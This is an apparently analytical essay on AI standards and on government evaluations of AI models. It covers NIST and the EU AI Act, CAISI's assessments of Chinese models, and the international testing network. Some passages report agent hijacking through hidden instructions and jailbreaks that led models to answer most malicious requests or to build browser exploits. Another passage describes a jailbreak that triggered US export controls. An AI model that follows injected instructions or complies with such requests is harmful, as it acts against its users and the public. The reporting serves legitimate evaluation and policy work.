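It is unclear whether NIST counts any of this as a product of the Initiative, which is not known to have produced a completed agent standard by early December. International standards normally take years, so that is not a bad record for less than ten months. But so far, foreign governments have no finished standard from the Initiative that they could adopt in place of a law.

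*NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, an article by lawyers published on Mondaq, predicts that NIST guidance will become the standard in practice even without legal force, and that American leadership in international bodies will eventually affect regulation at home and abroad. If so, foreign laws could incorporate American standards instead of being replaced by them.

### The European case: standards that make a law usable

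The AI Act requires a company that sells a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, to have a quality management system. The company needs to know what records to keep, who must approve a change and what to do when something goes wrong. The Act leaves much of that detail to "harmonised standards", which European bodies write at the Commission's request.

The European Commission then checks each standard against the Act. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. A company can use other methods, but it has to show that they meet the legal requirement.

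Harmonised standards divide the work sensibly. Elected politicians impose a duty, engineers work out how to meet it, and the Commission checks that the engineers have not weakened it. The standards committee can update a method without any change to the Act. A small company also gets a list of steps to follow, whereas with the law alone it might have needed a lawyer. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) argues that harmonised standards create legal certainty and help turn regulation into "usable engineering practice".

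However, the arrangement gives private committees a lot of influence over public law. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, concerned the Commission's oversight of the process. The complainant had asked about transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and about the range of experts in JTC 21. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency matters in the Sudmark example because citizens who can't find out who proposed a statistical rule, or why, can't easily object to it.

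### How complete are the standards?

The Commission asked for the European standards in 2023. They were due by August 2025, but by April 2025 the standards bodies expected to finish in 2026 (Euronews, 2025). According to a newsletter by adamleonsmith, one reason is that existing international work did not cover some of the AI Act's requirements. The other reasons it gives are the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee.

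In autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work on AI standards. They postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. They also asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target. The measures also cut the number of stages before publication. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

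The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says that companies using the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act. No second standard is known to have gained that status by early December.

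| Subject | Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI management in any organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 |
| Quality management under the AI Act | EN 18286 | Legal effect since October 2026 |
| Risk management under the AI Act | prEN 18228 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity under the AI Act | prEN 18282 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Automatic record-keeping | prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 | Drafts in July 2026 |
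| Testing of AI | ISO/IEC 42119 series | In development in July 2026 |
| Contents of incident reports | ISO/IEC 25870 | In development in July 2026 |
| Attacker uplift | NIST draft guideline | Open for comment until February 2027 |

General management standards are the furthest advanced. Meeting them can show that a company has a sound testing procedure, but not whether its model is dangerous. The gap is largest for frontier models, because the Commission's request for standards concerns high-risk systems, and developers of general-purpose models rely on the voluntary code of practice.

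The EU gave missing standards as one reason for postponing its high-risk AI rules to December 2027 and August 2028. American and European businesses had both called for a delay, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. If a law waits for its standards, the people who write them, many of whom work for the companies concerned, can postpone it by working slowly. EU legislators limited that risk by choosing fixed dates. The rules will now apply whether or not the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

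### What would settle the dispute

The main test of the European claim comes in December 2027. If companies have a full set of standards by then, and authorities accept the evidence produced with them, the standards will have made the law workable. If the duties begin without those standards, each company will have to guess what the Act requires, and American critics will have a much stronger argument that the EU legislated too early.

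The American claim needs a different test. About a dozen developers have trained models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If NIST finishes its uplift guideline in 2027, researchers could check how many of them run the guideline's test as written, publish the result and delay a release when the result is bad. A foreign law that requires the test adds little if all 12 do, but if the three with the weakest safeguards refuse, the voluntary standard has failed where people most needed it. Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice suggests that complete participation is unlikely.

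Even 12 out of 12 would be hard to interpret, because these developers also sell in Europe and might be testing to comply with the AI Act. A fairer trial would use a risk that no major law covers yet.

Some of the disagreement would remain whatever such evidence showed. A standard can replace the part of a law that describes how to measure uplift, but it cannot compel an unwilling developer to comply. A committee of engineers also has no good claim to decide how much danger the public should accept. On this point the European view is stronger in principle, although Europe has a poor record of meeting deadlines.

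### What "dominance" can mean

"Dominance" is an odd aim in an organisation where each country has one vote. In a ballot of 40 countries, the United States would need 26 others to pass a draft, while 11 European countries voting together could block it. Lutnick's list applies "dominance" to the standards themselves, whereas the launch announcement for the AI Agent Standards Initiative promised to cement American dominance "at the technological frontier" but only "leadership" in standards bodies.

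Countries gain their practical advantages before the vote. The country that supplies the first draft sets the text that everyone else has to amend. Countries with many experts can attend every working group, while a small standards body may have only one person covering all of AI. The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, provides SC 42's secretariat, which handles the agenda and documents, though it has to act neutrally. Test data may matter most, because if the US centre has run 40 evaluations and another delegation has run none, the Americans will usually win an argument about what works.

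Companies can also set standards without going through the committees. If the leading American developers all adopt one open protocol for agents, it may become the world's standard before SC 42 has drafted its own. The Initiative's support for open-source protocols could help bring this about.

American influence in ISO and IEC has less effect in the EU, because the Commission decides which standards gain legal effect under the AI Act. Although the international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since 2023, the Europeans wrote EN 18286 for the Act. JTC 21 may adopt international standards, but its stated scope is to support primarily EU "legislation, policies, principles, and values". Countries without the staff to check whether an international standard suits them are more likely to adopt it unchanged. The WTO agreement lets developing countries depart from standards that do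 not suit their needs, but they can use this right only if they recognize the mismatch.

Announcing a plan to dominate may also undermine it. American delegates need other countries' votes, and a Japanese or Brazilian expert who has read Lutnick's list has reason to look for a hidden commercial advantage in the next American draft, even if its statistics are sound.

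## Can a body that promotes national industry test models impartially?

American experts will win arguments in standards committees only if other delegations believe the US centre's test results, and the centre's mandate gives them a reason to doubt those results. The centre tests "adversary" models and is also the main government contact for the American companies that compete with those models' developers, so it has a motive to judge foreign models more harshly than domestic ones. The centre's defenders can reply that this motive is harmless as long as the centre publishes its methods, because anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test.

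Since September 2025 the centre has published several assessments of Chinese models, which show how far that reply holds.

### An instruction about Chinese models

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the centre to study Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate". The instruction appears under a heading about free speech and American values in the text reproduced by AGORA (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In the same passage, the White House told federal buyers to deal only with developers whose models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". American developers therefore face a political test too, but purchasing officials apply it, and the passage contains no instruction for the centre to publish anything about the slant of American models.

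The instruction determines whose models the centre examines for censorship, but not what the centre finds. Because it includes the words "as appropriate", it also doesn't guarantee that the findings will be made public.

### DeepSeek in 2025

The centre's evaluation of DeepSeek came out on 30 September 2025. It compared three of the Chinese company's models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The centre used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and the centre had built others privately with academics and other federal agencies.

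According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. The evaluation also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

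The gap between 94% and 8% is easy to interpret. A ratio of 12 is less informative because it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and the difference matters to a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email. The cost finding depends on which models are compared. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for the same results. GPT-5 mini is a small model, and a larger American one might well have cost more than DeepSeek's.

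MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes the report's disclaimers that including a model does not imply endorsement, "nor does it assert their superiority over any other model", and that the measurements have known "methodological limitations". But in the press release, Commerce Secretary Lutnick did claim superiority, saying that the report clearly showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

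Readers abroad could easily take the US government report and Lutnick's statement as one message. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) picked out the phrase "adversary AI", which also appears in Lutnick's statement.

The centre's next assessment was less one-sided. In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It tested for censorship in four languages by measuring the average share of party talking points that a model's answers matched. Kimi K2 matched about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and it was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. If CAISI had only wanted to embarrass Moonshot, it could have published the Chinese figure alone. The results table also shows that Kimi K2 had the highest score of seven models on one mathematics test, 93.1% to GPT-5's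 91.8%, although the key findings don't mention this.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. It combined nine benchmarks into one score using a method borrowed from school examinations, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from all the results together. On the resulting scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

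The centre concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, but DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models only two months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that V4 Pro trailed most in abstract reasoning, hacking and software, and nearly matched the best American models in mathematics.

The centre found that the Chinese model, V4 Pro, was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This time the centre explained how it had chosen the American model. It excluded American models that performed much worse or cost much more per unit of text, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

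CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published that summer, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it came out on 16 June. It matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking. Both gaps are shorter than the eight months the centre had reported for V4 Pro in May. A body that wanted to flatter American industry would have been reluctant to publish these results.

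GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking well. The centre tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none worked. Attacks that an automated system tailored to the model eventually worked, but they took more attempts than against other open-weight models and fewer than against closed American ones. DeepSeek had done badly on this type of test, so another Chinese company's good result suggests that the test measures something about the models and not just where they come from.

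The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a web browser's software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

| Chinese model | Published | American models compared on capability | Main result | Most favourable result for the Chinese model | Censorship results |
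|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark | None among the key findings | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best Chinese model yet, behind on hacking and software | Top score on a mathematics test | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind | Cheaper on five of seven benchmarks | No |
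| GLM-5.2 | Summer 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Level with a six-month-old American model | Resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks | No |

### Which results can others reproduce?

The centre's results for Chinese open-weight models are unusually easy to check, because a university with enough computing power can download the same files the centre used. The GLM-5.2 report lists the chips, the settings and the budget for each task. It also says that the centre first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure it was running the model properly. For the mathematics tests, the centre used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

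The tests include both public and private ones. The table shows a selection from the GLM-5.2 report, with scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Can outsiders run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics competition | 97.8 | 98.7 | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 | Yes |
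| ExploitBench | Turning a known software flaw into an attack | 21.4 | 40.7 | Yes |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | Yes |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | No |

The claim that GLM-5.2 lags does not depend on secret tests. The largest gap, 36 points, is on the private benchmark, which a sceptic might suspect the centre designed to suit American models, but the gap on the public hacking puzzles is 31 points.

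A testing body also has a good reason to keep some tests private. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model then scores well without having become more capable. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report on V4 Pro, and the model looked better on those than on the centre's. The centre replied that it had committed to its own set in advance and had not picked benchmarks by their results. Outsiders can confirm this only if the centre publishes the list, or a digital fingerprint of it, before testing begins.

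The results on hijacking and most of those on safeguards, including the ones that favour GLM-5.2, are the hardest to check because they come from private tests. The exception is the finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build a browser attack, which comes from tasks in the public ExploitBench. The American models' capability scores are also hard for outsiders to check, because the centre ran GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with some of their safeguards switched off, and ordinary customers cannot buy those versions. A Chinese laboratory could therefore verify GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench but not Mythos Preview's.

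Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests on two of the same models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. It chose them as candidates for the strongest open-weight model at the time of their release. That choice is consistent with the US centre's ranking but does not confirm the size of the gap.

In July 2026 the two institutes also published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models built a complete attack in 20 of 41 tasks, while neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 completed any. A joint study makes it harder for one government to bias the result, but it is weaker evidence than a separate replication because a flaw in the shared method would mislead both institutes.

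Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that earlier methods of testing agents checked only the final outcome, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight, and missed serious mistakes along the way. Several of the centre's benchmarks also score only the outcome. This limits what the scores reveal about safety, but it does not obviously favour either country's models.

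### Did American models face the same tests?

The American models and GLM-5.2 faced the same capability tests, but the centre tested their safeguards under different conditions, though with the same questions. It tested the American models with the filters that their developers add for public use, and GLM-5.2 without any added filters, as it would run on a customer's own server. The centre did not test Z.ai's online service, and it warned in its report that results there might differ.

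These conditions suit a hospital choosing between running GLM-5.2 itself and paying for GPT-5.5. They do not show that Chinese developers care less about safeguards than American ones, because every American model in that part of the report was closed and GLM-5.2 is open. Adding an American open-weight model, such as gpt-oss, which the centre used in 2025, would help separate the effect of nationality from that of openness. The report does acknowledge that users can remove the safeguards of any open-weight model they run themselves, so its figures show only the minimum danger.

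The censorship test has a different weakness, which is that all its questions concerned the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, although the centre put them to GPT-5 as well as to Chinese models. A fair test would also include questions on which the American government has a preferred answer, and an American model might do worse on those. The results can support the claim that a model repeats Beijing's views, but not that American models are politically neutral.

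A more serious imbalance comes from what the centre chooses to publish. Suppose it tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds three dangerous flaws in each group. If it publishes every Chinese assessment and sends the American ones privately to the developers, the public will see three flaws in Chinese models and none in American ones. Every published number would be accurate, so repeating the published tests would not reveal the imbalance.

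The centre's record looks somewhat like this, since each of the assessments above examines a Chinese model and includes American models only for comparison. The developers also tell the public little about the centre's findings on American models. Transformer noted that the OpenAI and Anthropic documents that credit the British institute with finding vulnerabilities credit the American centre with none.

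Differences in access could explain part of this without any bias. The centre can download Chinese open-weight models without permission, but it sees unreleased American models only with their developers' agreement. Developers might withdraw that agreement if they expected a critical public report just before a launch. However, this explains the centre's silence about unreleased models much better than its silence about models already on sale.

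### The halt in June

In June 2026 White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the administration carried out that month's executive order on AI and security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. The centre continued to test models internally. White House officials had also ordered it to take down its May announcement about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

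The report describes a struggle over who should evaluate models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, and OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the centre's role. David Sacks, the investor who had been President Trump's AI czar, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the release of new models.

The halt was short or incomplete for Chinese models. The study of Kimi K3 appeared in July, before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights, and the GLM-5.2 report followed. Both publicised the hacking abilities of models that criminals can run without supervision. That does not fit the security case for secrecy, which is that criminals could use a public table of hacking scores to choose a model.

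Members of Congress from both parties objected, mostly because they valued the work on China. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and praised the centre for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid them.

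In an August letter, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify blocking the reports, removing the documents on testing agreements and ousting two of the centre's leaders (Khanna, 2026). He wanted answers by 1 September. Khanna also complained that the centre's latest assessments of Chinese models omitted propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test for them in future. The reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 support his complaint, as neither contains a censorship result.

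The centre may have dropped the censorship test to concentrate on more dangerous abilities, or because someone in the administration no longer wanted to criticise Beijing on this subject. The published assessments do not give a reason. Neither Budd nor Khanna specifically asked for assessments of American models, which would have done more to show that the centre was impartial.

By 8 November, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had "stopped publishing research". That is too broad if research includes general guidance, because the practices for handling incidents came out in October and NIST published the centre's draft on measuring uplift in November. These documents explain how to test or manage a model but do not report how any particular model performed. The description fits assessments of named models better, because in November the centre's web page still showed the summer's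 GLM-5.2 assessment under its news.

General guidance rarely embarrasses a company, so continuing to publish it says little about the centre's independence.

### An informal line to the White House

The same Associated Press report cited two anonymous former officials as saying that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration would politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

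Others thought that being closer to the president could give the centre prominence and perhaps money, both of which it could use. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" and needed them to recruit experts for temporary spells in government, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

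More money would improve the tests, and more influence might make officials act on the results, but neither would help an outsider judge whether someone in the White House had softened a finding before publication. An informal arrangement makes this especially hard to judge, because no public document sets out what the White House may ask the scientists to change. Congress could provide the same money and standing by statute, with rules on who may see or delay a report.

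The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. The administration has also been secretive about its voluntary testing framework for AI models. After a freedom of information lawsuit, it reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

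A private evaluator would not necessarily be more impartial. OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted the work of independent evaluation firms, but the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. The centre does not depend on developers for its budget, so it has a better claim to independence from any single company than a firm that needs developers' contracts. Its weakness is that it depends on an administration that wants American companies to win.

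### How to check the tester

The centre's published assessments do not look rigged against Chinese models. They include results that favour DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and other laboratories can rerun many of the tests. Doubt about the centre's impartiality comes mainly from what it has not published about American models, so better methods for testing Chinese models would not remove it.

A rule on publication would help readers check whether the centre is impartial. The centre could commit to assessing every model that sets a new high on its combined scale, wherever the developer is based, and to publishing the results in the same format within, say, 60 days of the model's release. It would not need developers' consent, because it could test the versions on public sale. If a model built a working attack, the centre could report that fact but keep the details confidential. After ten such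 reports, anyone could count how many American models had received an unfavourable one.

Having outsiders repeat the private tests would settle the doubts about them. The centre could lend PortBench and its hijacking test to another institute under a confidentiality agreement. Britain's is the obvious candidate, but it is a close partner of the American centre and depends on American developers for access to their unreleased models. The results would carry more weight in Asia if Singapore's institute confirmed them too. DeepSeek would have to explain its own figures if other testers also found V4 Pro about eight months behind, whereas a lag of two months would require the centre to explain its choice of benchmarks.

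Congress could also give the director a fixed term and require the commerce secretary to publish reasons for any early dismissal. The White House removed one director after four days in 2026, which may make successors hesitate to publish bad news about a leading American company. A fixed term would make it safer for the next director to follow the publication rule when an American model has a dangerous flaw, though it would not prove that past assessments were fair.

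## Can institutes with different mandates still work together?

British or Singaporean scientists can repeat the US centre's private tests only if the governments involved let them exchange tests, results and sometimes models. Ten institutes and offices have had a network for such exchanges since November 2024. Among its members, the EU AI Office enforces a law, the British institute only advises, and the American centre has orders to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. Any joint work has to fit all of these mandates.

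### From Seoul to San Diego

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition" to build the network. Their statement, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), says their cooperation might include sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents, and building tests and datasets together.

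The institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as the network's first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The ten founding members included Kenya, which had not joined the Seoul statement, but not Germany or Italy, which had. In its mission statement of 21 November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations" and chose four areas of work: research, testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and helping countries at all levels of development take part.

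The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in the first week of December 2025. It kept the same ten members, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the old name. The British and American institutes had dropped the word from their names earlier that year, so the new name probably suited them.

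None of the three texts mentions national regulation. The Seoul statement comes closest, because the leaders wanted a common scientific understanding to "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". In the mission statement, the members promised only to act "in line with our mandates", and they attached "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to each of the four areas of work. Membership therefore does not require the American centre to accept the EU's AI Act or the EU AI Office to defend it. The vague wording also allows members to withhold results or models without breaking a promise.

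### Three joint exercises

The network has mostly worked on how to test models.

| Exercise | Named participants | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| First, October–November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | One model's mathematics, its faithfulness to a given text, and its knowledge in 14 languages |
| Second, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | How well models follow safety rules in different languages |
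| Third, July 2025 | The same nine | Whether AI agents leak data, commit fraud or solve hacking puzzles |

In the first exercise, the three institutes ran the same public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to Singapore AISI, they knew some of the benchmarks were probably too easy but wanted to learn how to run a test together. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that the institutes found minor differences in method could change the results.

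That November the American and British institutes also published results from their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results are for Anthropic model* (2024) describes the tests as "separate but complementary". This approach let the two institutes test more, but neither fully checked the other's figures.

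The third exercise shows most clearly why results differ. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British, European and Australian testers gave two models 119 hacking puzzles and ten attempts at each. The institutes agreed on a common set-up, then each changed different settings.

Models often solved a puzzle on one attempt and failed it on another. One model had mixed results on 45 of the 79 puzzles in the easier of the two sets. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt. An institute that reports the average success rate will publish 20%. One that counts a puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds will publish about 89%, because the chance of failing all ten is about 11%. A reader who saw only the two percentages might think the institutes had tested different models.

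Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, also made one model do worse but barely affected the other. Seah and colleagues identify the sensitive one as Model E, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, identifies it as Model F. The labels are probably swapped in the summary, because the testers had limited Model F's randomness in other ways, which would explain why temperature affected it less.

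Singapore led the other half of the exercise, which tested two agents on tasks in nine languages. The better agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed between 14% and 35%. These figures overstate the danger, because refusing a harmless task also counted as a failure. Singapore and its partners also used two AI models as judges, whose verdicts differed from those of human reviewers an average of 23% and 28% of the time. In one case, the judges did not flag a request to move money out of stolen accounts.

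The human reviewers did not always agree either. For example, they had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Countries with different privacy laws could reasonably give different answers, so even a technical exercise can involve national rules.

### The missing American name

The United States is not named as a participant in the second or third exercise. Lutnick's new mandate cannot explain its absence from the second, because he issued it four months after that exercise. The change of administration in January 2025 might explain it, but no public reason is known.

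American scientists were still in the network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the United States among the attendees of a directors' meeting in July 2025, when the network published the third exercise. The hacking tests also used software that the US centre had written and made public.

In July 2026, network members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. They had just completed their first good-practice guidance, written for private companies and other outside bodies that test models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and record what happened. The guidance builds on a NIST publication, which gives the US some influence over how other countries test, whether or not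 the US joins the next exercise. The members planned to turn to AI agents next.

### What institutes should share

Canada's institute wrote a companion piece to the guidance on what evaluators should disclose. It recommended that evaluators be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold dangerous material such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons, and details of successful jailbreaks.

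This is good advice for publications, but institutes can share more with each other. They should at least exchange every setting that could change a score, including the number of attempts, the temperature and the scoring rule. An institute that finds a working jailbreak should tell the developer first and then any other institute testing the same model, which might otherwise spend weeks rediscovering it.

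Results for unreleased models are harder to share, partly because the institutes' mandates differ. If the British institute found a serious flaw in an unreleased American model and told the EU AI Office, the Office could question the developer and might eventually fine it. The developer would then have a reason to deny the British testers access next time. To avoid this, institutes could agree with each developer in advance which foreign bodies will see the results, with an exception for immediate danger. The EU would lose little, because the Office can itself demand access to a model and mainly needs good methods for testing it.

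So far the network has largely avoided this problem. Llama 3.1 was already public when the three institutes tested it, and the hacking tests in the third exercise used two open-source models under false names, so no government had to approve the transfer of a secret American system.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

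The order gave no details of the security concern. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, Amazon had reported a jailbreak that the government believed could give Fable's users the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, and that public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak. If that is right, the order protected very little. But Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, and the government did not publish evidence that outsiders could check.

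The British institute had tested both models before their release. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a record of a House of Lords debate on 16 June, one member said the institute had found ways round the models' safeguards and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister did not dispute this and declined to comment on American export decisions. The British tests had apparently worked as intended by finding weaknesses, but Britain could not delay the launch or prevent the shutdown that followed.

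The Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future model releases. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

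The next day, Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary now at the Brookings Institution, criticised the controls in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes to export American AI* (Kerry, 2026). He argued that they treated allies as adversaries and would encourage allies to treat the US the same way. He compared the damage to the distrust of American technology after Edward Snowden's 2013 surveillance leaks. He wanted the administration to revive safety reviews through the international network, "including for leading-edge models".

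### British testers wait their turn

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the British institute test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the committee chair Liam Byrne that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". De Zoete doesn't criticise Anthropic or the US government in the quoted passages.

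On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to Reuters, the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The voluntary scheme in the June executive order follows the same sequence.

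The British government avoided open criticism. In a statement, it stressed its close work with Washington and said that AI's risks "do not stop at national borders". According to a Telegraph report relayed in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, it lobbied privately for access and the White House relented. LBC also attributed the refusal over Mythos 5.1 to the White House request. That is possible if the policy was as old as the American official claimed, but Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before the request became public, and Business Standard reported that Anthropic had given no explanation.

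On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is limited evidence of restored access, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Narayan did not list every model under test. He said that, after talks with the Americans, he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

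Infosecurity Magazine went further than Reuters, reporting that the Trump administration had blocked every testing body outside the United States. De Zoete's letter supports this claim only for Mythos 5.1 at its release.

### Who should secure their systems first?

The American reason is serious. A model that finds software flaws quickly is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them. If American officials see the model first, they can warn banks and hospitals while few people have access to it.

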